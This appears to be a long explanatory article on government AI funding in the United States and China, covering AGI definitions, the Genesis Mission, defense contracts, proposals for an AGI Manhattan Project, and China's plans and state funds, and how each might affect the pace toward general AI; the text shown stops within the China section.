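# The government-funded AI race among the United States, China, Japan and Russia, and its effect on the pace toward general AI

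## What counts as a government-funded race toward general AI

The United States, China, Japan and Russia all spend public money on artificial intelligence, and their leaders often defend the spending by pointing to one another. The best-known example is Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The goal in most versions of this race is general AI, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Private companies build most of the strongest systems, while governments fund research, buy the products, help with land and electricity, and sometimes own part of the company.

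Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, or the stock of chips that supplies it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics chips at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, so a model can stop being one when others surpass it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, are available for anyone to download and run, so its maker can't take it back after release.

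### Definitions of general AI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for machines that could replace human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Definitions have multiplied since then, and who counts as close to general AI depends on which one is used.

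The most influential definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That was too vague for a contract. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts to write one. Under an agreement that came to light in December 2024, AGI meant systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In April 2026 they made the payments independent of technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. If the profit test were applied to an international race, a laboratory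 that gave away a model as capable as any human would never pass it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale instead, called Levels of AGI. It separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (how many tasks it does that well), so a pocket calculator counts as superhuman but narrow. The levels run from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that there is no settled procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, have since proposed comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half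 the sample in each. They consider existing tests too patchy to make this comparison reliably.

A third approach, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), scores AI systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult, set at 100%. It adds up scores in ten equally weighted areas borrowed from human intelligence testing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

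Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as general AI depends on the definition. At its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said soon afterwards that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a researchers' association, observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test. The model scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on a test of office workflows. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived with the first large language models. If so, every country that has built one reached general AI years ago. At the other extreme, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar that requires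 beating the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, which no system has done.

The plain definition, doing most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, falls between these. It requires AI to match people, not outperform them as OpenAI's charter does, and it concerns work rather than the underlying mental abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test. Nearly all the competing definitions come from Western institutions, which keep revising them. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu about why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, remarks that Chinese developers have been catching up quickly but had no part in writing the definitions.

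### Three things people call a race

Companies can compete for AI customers without government involvement or the goal of building general AI. Such competition should lower prices, bring launches closer together and push out weaker firms, and all three are happening. In China, more than a hundred language models had appeared by mid-2023, and the price war that followed cut the cost of using them by more than 90%, according to Wang in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. OpenAI launched Astra in the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models.

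States compete for military or economic advantage. A sign of this competition is that a government changes its budget, purchases or trade laws when a rival acts. Wang gives a possible example. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, two Chinese ministries set up a 60-billion-yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for AI companies. But the fund may not have been a response, since officials rarely design one that large in days. The American government states its motive openly. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

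An essay in Lawfare argues that, short of conquering a peaceful competitor, an AI arms race has no finish line. It also objects to the race metaphor because discoveries are very hard to keep from others. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate contests between the United States and China, including bringing AI into national security agencies and spreading it through the economy. A country can lead in one of these contests and trail in another for decades.

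A race to general AI needs two or more competitors who have each made general AI the goal, who spend more on it than customers would repay, and who speed up, cut testing or become secretive when they learn of the other's progress. There is a fair case that companies are in such a race. OpenAI's charter makes AGI the company's mission. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He argues that the existing race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the United States, and that the contest between the United States and China began as a fiction.

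The evidence that governments are racing toward AGI is uneven. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that took hold among American officials after ChatGPT appeared: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI, but the recommendation did not itself provide funding. *Against racing to AGI* denied in 2025 that a race had begun, but acknowledged that the rhetoric was heading that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found no obvious public sign, in China's words or actions, that it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). It also warned that China might feel compelled to start racing if the story of a race took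 hold.

Public behavior is weak evidence about a secret program, so it cannot rule one out. Two national governments would clearly be in a race if each budgeted money for general AI by name and cited the other's progress as the reason.

### How a state can pay for AI

Grants to researchers are the oldest form of government funding and, in the American records, the largest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts $15.9 billion in federal AI grants between 2013 and 2024. Agencies and armies also buy software or commission systems, and these American purchases came to about $4.6 billion over the same years. A state can also build computers and let researchers or companies use them. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), which summarizes the same material, lists 85 AI supercomputers with public backing in China in 2025 and 41 in North America. These counts don't account for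 the size of the machines, so China's 85 don't necessarily provide more computing power than North America's 41.

Subsidies include cash, tax relief and cheap loans. A government can also support sellers of domestic technology by ordering firms to buy it, in which case the buyers pay instead of the treasury. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, find that China is moving from direct spending toward such mandates as local budgets tighten.

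States also take shares in companies. China does much of this through government guidance funds, which pass public capital to regional funds and then to private venture capitalists, who choose the companies. The American government now takes shares too. It has put $26.5 billion into 29 deals since January 2025, including a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. That total covers minerals and energy as well as chips.

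Cheap land and power are the hardest form of government support to see. A January 2025 executive order directed American agencies to offer federal land for lease to builders of frontier data centers and to speed up their permits. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) describes reducing the risk of data center and energy construction as one of the main ways the US government now steers the AI market. A lease below the market price or a permit granted a year early is worth a great deal to a company, but neither appears in tables of AI spending.

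### Why national totals are hard to compare

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, 2-trillion-yuan ($295 billion) plan for data centers, and the story spread worldwide. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had given the same number 18 months earlier, as a projection of the total investment the buildout would attract, which included more than the state's own money.

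The size of Chinese guidance funds depends on what is counted. Wang puts their committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024. Excluding funds for infrastructure partnerships, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion. These totals don't measure what companies have received, and only about a quarter of guidance-fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to firms connected with AI. European figures have a similar flaw, because long-term purchasing agreements there usually state the maximum that can be spent. American records show the sums that agencies are legally bound to pay. Stanford HAI therefore reports the European and American figures separately and doesn't rank them.

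It can also be hard to separate government money from private money. The robot maker Unitree is a private firm whose investors include a state-backed internet fund and funds from Beijing and Shanghai, as well as Tencent and Alibaba. A 100-billion-yuan national venture fund that China launched in 2025 is supposed to draw in a trillion yuan of regional and private capital. Some analysts count the 100 billion and others the trillion, both in good faith, which changes the result tenfold.

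The most serious attempt at a direct comparison found little spending that could be compared. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) looked for Chinese central government spending on AI research and development that was more than an aspiration. Out of billions of dollars in announcements, it found $138 million that might be comparable with American civilian spending. *China's AI Spending Difficult to Compare, Harder to Assess*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, stresses that this figure is not China's total. The programs with usable data made up about a tenth of China's civilian research spending. CSET had estimated the total at a few billion dollars for 2018, and at most ten billion.

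The comparison also left out defense, although the Department of Defense accounts for 74% of the American contract spending on AI that Stanford HAI could trace for 2024. Outsiders don't know how much more the United States, China and Russia spend through classified budgets. The totals also depend on what counts as AI spending. The framework in OECD's *Measuring AI investment* includes skills, data infrastructure and computing hardware, which a narrower count of research grants would leave out.

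A country's total over time is of some use if it is counted the same way each year, and so is a comparison within one funding channel. A ranking of the four countries by "AI spending" mostly reflects how they publish their accounts. In the United States, however, private investment is so much larger than federal AI spending that no accounting choice could make the federal figure the larger one.

### Measuring the pace

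The pace toward general AI is how fast the best systems gain the abilities that a given definition of general AI requires. Researchers measure it in three main ways.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a benchmark index combines many benchmarks into one number so that models from different years can be compared on one scale. The number depends heavily on the test conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both results are valid, but a difference that large could easily reverse the ranking of two laboratories whose scores are a few points apart. A test on which the best model scores 99.9% also can't measure any further progress.

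Task length is easier to grasp. It measures how long a piece of work a model can finish on its own, and evaluators usually express it as the time a skilled person would need, at a stated success rate. Huxiu puts Astra at 12 hours if it has to succeed half the time, but at only 70 minutes if it has to succeed four times out of five. Headlines tend to report the 12-hour figure, though an employer would care about the 70-minute one.

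The remaining method is to name an ability in advance and record the date when a system first shows it. For example, TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and declined to argue over AGI. The critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have listed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Dated targets are hard to fudge afterwards, as long as someone other than the developer decides whether the system has met them.

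Extrapolating any of these is risky. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. A straight line through the two scores would reach 100% around the start of 2029, but the whole gain came from seven of the ten areas. The scores for speed, memory retrieval and memory storage did not change, and storage was at zero both times. Under a definition that requires every area, general AI arrives only when the slowest area gets there, and the average can rise faster without that area improving at all.

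Three questions remain about the four governments: what they are funding, whether their rivalry brings general AI any sooner, and which is ahead.

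## The United States: public research, purchasing and support for private laboratories

American government spending on AI is easy to overstate because federal money goes through several stages. The president requests it, Congress appropriates it (gives an agency the legal right to spend it), the agency commits it through a grant or contract, and the recipient draws it down, often over years. Officials can announce a pledge at any point, even before Congress has approved the money.

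### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national program for using AI in science, on November 24, 2025. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a race for "global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The order put the Department of Energy in charge. The department traces its origins to the Manhattan Project and runs 17 national laboratories, with very large supercomputers and decades of experimental data.

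The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 90 days to find the computing power. The department had 270 days to demonstrate a first version of a shared platform. The platform was to link the laboratories' computers, data and AI models, and eventually robotic laboratories that run experiments under AI direction. The order provided no new money. It made the demonstration and the later funding programs "subject to available appropriations", so they depended on funds Congress had already granted or might grant later.

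Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the program. He previously led research at IBM. The program is supposed to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. The department's list grew to 26 challenges, and *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, found that the department had drawn most of them from projects already under way at the national laboratories.

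### Pledged, appropriated and awarded

In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion for Genesis from over 15 agencies. The total covers research awards, datasets and research facilities, but the White House's announcement, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), does not break it down by agency or year. Little of this appears to be new money. Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also told the committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. An agency could therefore count a grant it would have made anyway toward the $5 billion.

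Congress has offered less than the White House wanted. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing at the Department of Energy, which would coordinate the department's Genesis work. The money would come from funds that Congress had appropriated for hydrogen projects under President Biden, according to Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. Both chambers rejected the request, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate committee's draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson. Until Congress passes a budget, the department is running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026.

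The technology companies have pledged about five times as much as the Senate draft contains. Eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Each company sets the price of its own credits, so their combined cost could be well below $2.4 billion. Scientists who learn on one firm's tools may also become its customers.

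| Amount | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Contributions from over 15 agencies | Pledged from agencies' budgets |
| $2.4 billion | Tools and computing credits from 11 companies | Pledged in kind |
| $1.2 billion | AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | Requested, rejected by both chambers |
| $467.8 million | Genesis work in three Energy Department offices, fiscal 2027 | Senate committee draft |
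| $265 million | AI for civilian science and nuclear security, 2025 budget law | Appropriated |
| $320 million | The platform and its models | Awarded |
| $293 million | First open call for research teams | Offered to applicants |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. IFP found that most of the award money came from the department's regular appropriations, with some from the 2025 budget law. The department's announcements report the amounts awarded, not the amounts paid, and teams with larger awards will draw the money over three years.

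### What the projects do

The open call brought in more than 5,000 proposals, a record for the department, Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In July the department selected 278 of them. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection only opens negotiations, and the department can still withdraw an offer. The smaller awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, enough for a few researchers to show that an idea works.

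In October the department announced 18 more projects, including 12 larger ones worth a combined $159 million. It counts 297 projects in the first-year cohort, one more than the total from the two announcements.

The biggest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Under the October awards, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of its experimental fusion device. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that models trained on it can help engineer hardier crops. A team at MIT will speed up calculations in particle physics, and Fermilab will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. The White House's list of challenges for Genesis also includes faster design and testing of parts for conventional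 and nuclear weapons.

The October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026), mostly uses "Super Intelligence" where the July announcement had "AI". The projects described above apply AI to fusion, enzymes, geothermal wells and other subjects, and none of them is an attempt to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

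Nearly all of the Genesis money pays for the use of AI in science. The executive order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", large models trained for one scientific field. Two parts of the program come closer to general AI. One is a set of open-weight models that the Department of Energy (2026) began developing with Arcee, an American startup whose largest model has 400 billion parameters. For the first of them, Genesis-Science-1, the department is collecting scientific text, computer code, expert demonstrations and practice tasks that software can score automatically. Companies train general models on the same kinds of material, but the department wants a research assistant and has announced no budget for the models.

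The other is computing. Part of the rejected $1.2 billion was for running three new AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice. In 2025, Nvidia planned to use 100,000 of its chips in Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. The department intends Solstice for science, but a government with a machine that size could attempt a frontier model of its own if it also had the staff and wanted to.

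Genesis might speed up general AI indirectly. One of its challenges is to design more efficient chips, which AI companies would buy, by combining frontier models with data from chip factories. Any such effect is years off, and IFP notes that private firms already have more computing power, talent and money for this work than the federal laboratories do. IFP suggests that the department consider coordinating and reducing risk for others instead of leading alone.

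### The complaint about diverted research funds

Physicists worried early on that Genesis would take money from the Department of Energy's other science. In *DOE boost for AI, fusion could squeeze basic research*, Cho (2025) reported fears that new offices for AI and fusion would leave less money for the department's Office of Science, the largest American funder of the physical sciences.

In April 2026, two posts on the blog of Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, quantified the complaint. *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants* (Griffin, 2026) said that the department was moving nearly 10% of the office's $8.4 billion budget to Genesis. Almeida (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories had learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third, although Congress had kept the office's funding roughly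 steady.

The 10% looks high, because the $320 million for the platform and the $293 million call come to about 7% of $8.4 billion, and part of that money came from the 2025 budget law. The two posts don't contradict each other, since a shift of a few percent could still eliminate a third of the grants in one field if the cuts fell unevenly. Neither post is strong evidence, because the blog's owner has something to sell to anxious applicants.

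In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. Gil has also been asking Congress to appropriate more for scientific research generally, which would ease the conflict. But some money probably did move. If most of the funding for Genesis comes from a steady budget, other work must get less, except where the department was already doing the same research under another name. That exception may be large, because many of the challenges began as existing projects.

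The 2027 budget request is clearer evidence of the administration's priorities. It would have cut the Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion, while adding the $1.2 billion for AI and quantum computing. The House bill instead included $8.525 billion for the office, $125 million more than in 2026.

Both parties cite China when they argue over funding AI at the expense of other research. At a July hearing, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, Brian Babin, warned that Beijing had made AI a national priority "and is spending accordingly", according to ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, replied that cuts to science helped China.

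### Defense budgets and contracts

The Pentagon accounts for most of the federal AI contract spending that outsiders can trace. Its fiscal 2026 budget request was the first to list autonomy separately, at $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion was for drones and other uncrewed aircraft, with smaller amounts for ships, submarines and ground vehicles, and only about $1.2 billion for software and for making the systems work together. This total is a poor guide to spending on general AI, because most of the money would buy vehicles, and a drone doesn't need a frontier model to find its way home without a radio link.

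The contracts with frontier laboratories are much smaller. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes for military operations and office work. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, though news reports often added the four together and described them as $800 million in spending. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the maximum. In 2026 OpenAI pledged $200 million in tools and credits to Genesis, the same amount as its contract's ceiling.

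Contracts on this scale cover the use of existing models and some adaptation. Investors finance the training of the next model, which costs far more. The contracts may matter more for the relationship they create. A company that handles classified work gets cleared staff, secure computing and officials who know its products, but it also gets a customer that can later act against it.

In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of military work, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. In October it was nonetheless among the companies giving resources to Genesis, so the government was relying on the company in one program after trying to exclude it from another.

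### Land, permits and chips

The 2025 AI Action Plan is the administration's main statement of AI policy. The House Republican Policy Committee summarized the plan's aims in a memo as faster innovation, more domestic infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. The plan recommends more than 90 actions for federal agencies but provides no funding for them, since only Congress can appropriate money.

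Its infrastructure policy took effect through a separate order that Trump signed the same day, July 23, 2025. The order replaced the Biden administration's January order on leasing federal land. It covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI, the power lines and plants that serve them, and other projects in which a sponsor commits at least $500 million. Agencies must look for ways to shorten environmental reviews and make federal land available. The Commerce Department must arrange financial support, which may include loans, grants and tax incentives. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites for data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

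This help with sites and electricity benefits frontier developers more directly than most of Genesis does, because they need both for their next training run, whatever its purpose. It is also harder to tell what the help has achieved, because a company that builds on federal land might otherwise have built on private land a few months later, and no public account shows how many months an order saved.

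The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories in the United States and created a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips, won up to $6.6 billion in grants for its plants in Arizona. Companies receive the grants in stages as they meet construction and production targets, so payments can come years after the award.

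The government's stake in Intel came out of the same law. In August 2025 the administration agreed to put $8.9 billion into the company for shares amounting to about 10% of it. Washington had already promised Intel this money, $5.7 billion as grants it hadn't yet paid and $3.2 billion through a program for secure military chips. The deal didn't give the government a board seat. Its effect on frontier models is probably small for now, since developers train most of them on chips that Intel doesn't make. If Intel's factories became a real alternative to TSMC's, a war over Taiwan would disrupt American developers less.

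### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used its first recommendation to urge Congress to set up and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", a much higher bar than the plain definition of general AI.

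The commission proposed contracting with private companies rather than creating a secret government laboratory. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

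Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued for the program on the grounds that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. If AGI is that kind of technology and is only a few years away, the harm from coming second could far exceed the cost of the program. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that private laboratories could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies and that the government would end up running the work. A single national project might also be safer than several competing companies, because it could stop to test a system without losing customers to a rival.

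Critics have challenged the proposal on its own premises. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that if superintelligence gave its owner decisive power, a race for it would give the trailing state a reason to attack before it lost. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a similar case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that a program that size could not stay hidden because its data centers would be visible and vulnerable. They added that China might sabotage the data centers or begin a crash program of its own. Both arguments depend on the rival believing that the first state to build superintelligence would gain decisive power. A government that expects others to copy any breakthrough within months has little reason to start a war over it or to fund a Manhattan Project.

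A more practical objection would hold even if China did nothing. The physicists of the 1940s had one device to build and could tell whether it worked. Officials would have to decide when they had acquired AGI, and experts can't agree on a test for it. The wartime government also had no commercial industry to compete with. A national AI project would have to compete for staff and chips with companies already working on AGI, which could slow the firms it was meant to help.

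Policy since then has adopted the proposal's language more than its substance. The Genesis order explicitly compares its effort to the Manhattan Project. Faster permits and the use of federal sites, like the commission's DX rating, are meant to get private developers what they need sooner. The Pentagon's agreements resemble the contracts the commission wanted but are much smaller. But Genesis aims at scientific results rather than AGI, and it spreads its money over hundreds of teams. IFP contrasts its 26 goals with the Manhattan Project's single goal.

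Genesis differs from the Manhattan Project even more in scale. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American economic output in its most expensive year, and the same share today would be more than $120 billion. If agencies spent the entire $5 billion pledged to Genesis in one year, they would spend about a twenty-fifth as much.

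## China: state funds, industrial plans and the question of whether Beijing seeks general AI

China's central government publishes long-term goals for AI but leaves much of the funding to ministries, state banks, provinces and cities. Its national plans therefore contain many targets and few budgets, and finding out what China spends requires tracing funds through several levels of government.

### How a plan becomes money

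The "AI Plus" initiative shows how Chinese industrial policy usually moves from the central government to ministries and provinces. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set national targets for the use of AI, and ministries then wrote programs for their own sectors. The manufacturing program promotes the use of "three to five general purpose large models" in factories, according to CSET's translation. Provinces and cities add their own plans and provide much of the money. Every provincial plan for 2026–2030 mentions AI and computing power, and 30 of them mention large models, according to Huxiu's essay *美国下了一个“宇宙赌注”* ("America Has Placed a 'Cosmic Bet'", 2026).

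The priorities in a Five-Year Plan usually influence the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, according to a commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A governor may therefore back an AI company even when the national plan provides no money for general AI.

The support reaches developers in several forms. A city's investment fund can buy shares in them. Computing vouchers pay part of a company's bill for renting chips from an approved data center, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of these vouchers in July 2025. Some inland provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. The Five-Year Plan also encourages "government procurement of computing services", which gives data center builders a steadier income.

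Funding AI through dozens of local governments helps the technology spread but is a poor way to pay for one enormous training run. Local funds also tend to be cautious, because their managers can get into trouble for losing public money. In its AI Plus document, the State Council calls for better ways to share risk and exit investments, which suggests that officials in Beijing see this caution as a problem.

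### General AI in the national plans

The New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its numerical targets were for sales by the core AI industry, which were to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Companies were to lead in choosing the technology.

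Whether this plan mentioned general AI depends on the translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which could describe any chatbot. The term appears in a list of research topics under big data, where DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI data models". Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates the same phrase as "general artificial intelligence" and treats it as evidence that Beijing had AGI in mind from the start. One item in a list of eight research areas is weak evidence for that claim. The plan also expresses hope for intelligence that would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but that passage is about people and machines working together.

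China's leadership took up the term "general AI" after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member top decision-making body, promoted the development of general AI in a published meeting summary for the first time, according to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The Politburo called for attention to general AI, an innovative ecosystem and priority for preventing risks, as translated in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*. Two years later, at a Politburo study session on AI, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance and for AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications" (Xinhua, 2025).

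AI Plus followed in August 2025. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) aims for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also calls for research into new model architectures and more efficient training, which would be useful to any developer of general AI. But Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, observed in his newsletter High Capacity that the initiative does not directly mention AGI.

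The Five-Year Plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026 mentions general AI. In the English text of the *15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a sentence encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies ends with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence, quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". Under brain science, the plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

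The clause is less than half a sentence in a plan of about 140 pages. The plan's draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to Flanders-China's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence more than 50 times*. The clause sets no date and names no agency to lead the work. The plan uses much stronger language on computer chips, calling for "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs".

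### The main national funds

| Fund | Date | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| National AI industry fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Shares in AI companies |
| National venture guidance fund | Announced March 2025, launched that December | 100 billion yuan from the center, with a target of nearly 1 trillion including regional and private money | Young companies in advanced technology, including AI and robotics |

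The chip fund is the main investor in the AI fund, so adding the two together counts some money twice. The chip fund's largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance, and China's six biggest state banks supplied about a third of its capital. Like the other funds, it will invest over many years, so its total size can't be meaningfully compared with the current year's output or a yearly American budget.

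In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) puts the venture fund at $138 billion and lists robotics among its key areas. The $138 billion is the fund's trillion-yuan target, not the central government's own contribution.

Cities have their own funds, such as Shenzhen's 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robots, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). State-dominated banks are a larger source of finance for technology generally. At the end of 2024, small and medium-sized technology companies owed Chinese banks 3.27 trillion yuan, 21% more than a year earlier. No one has published how much of that lending went to AI developers, and a loan repaid with interest isn't public spending in the same sense as a grant.

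### Estimates of yearly public spending

The most widely repeated estimate is a June 2025 forecast by Bank of America. It put China's capital spending on AI that year at 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion), up to 48% more than in 2024, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. The bank expected the government to supply as much as 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of it, Tech Wire Asia reported. Most of the total was for data centers and energy, according to KrASIA's *China's AI spending could hit RMB 700 billion*.

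China budgeted 1.24 trillion yuan for all science and technology in 2025. If all 400 billion had come from that budget, AI would have taken nearly a third of it, which is hard to believe. The analysts were probably also counting state-owned companies, local construction and investment funds.

Researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University estimated that companies would spend 490 billion yuan in 2025. But if the government spends 400 billion of the 700 billion total estimated by Bank of America, only 300 billion is left for companies. Part of the difference may be that Zhang's group counted China's three big state-owned telecom operators as companies. A telecom data center could easily be counted as government investment in one estimate and corporate investment in the other.

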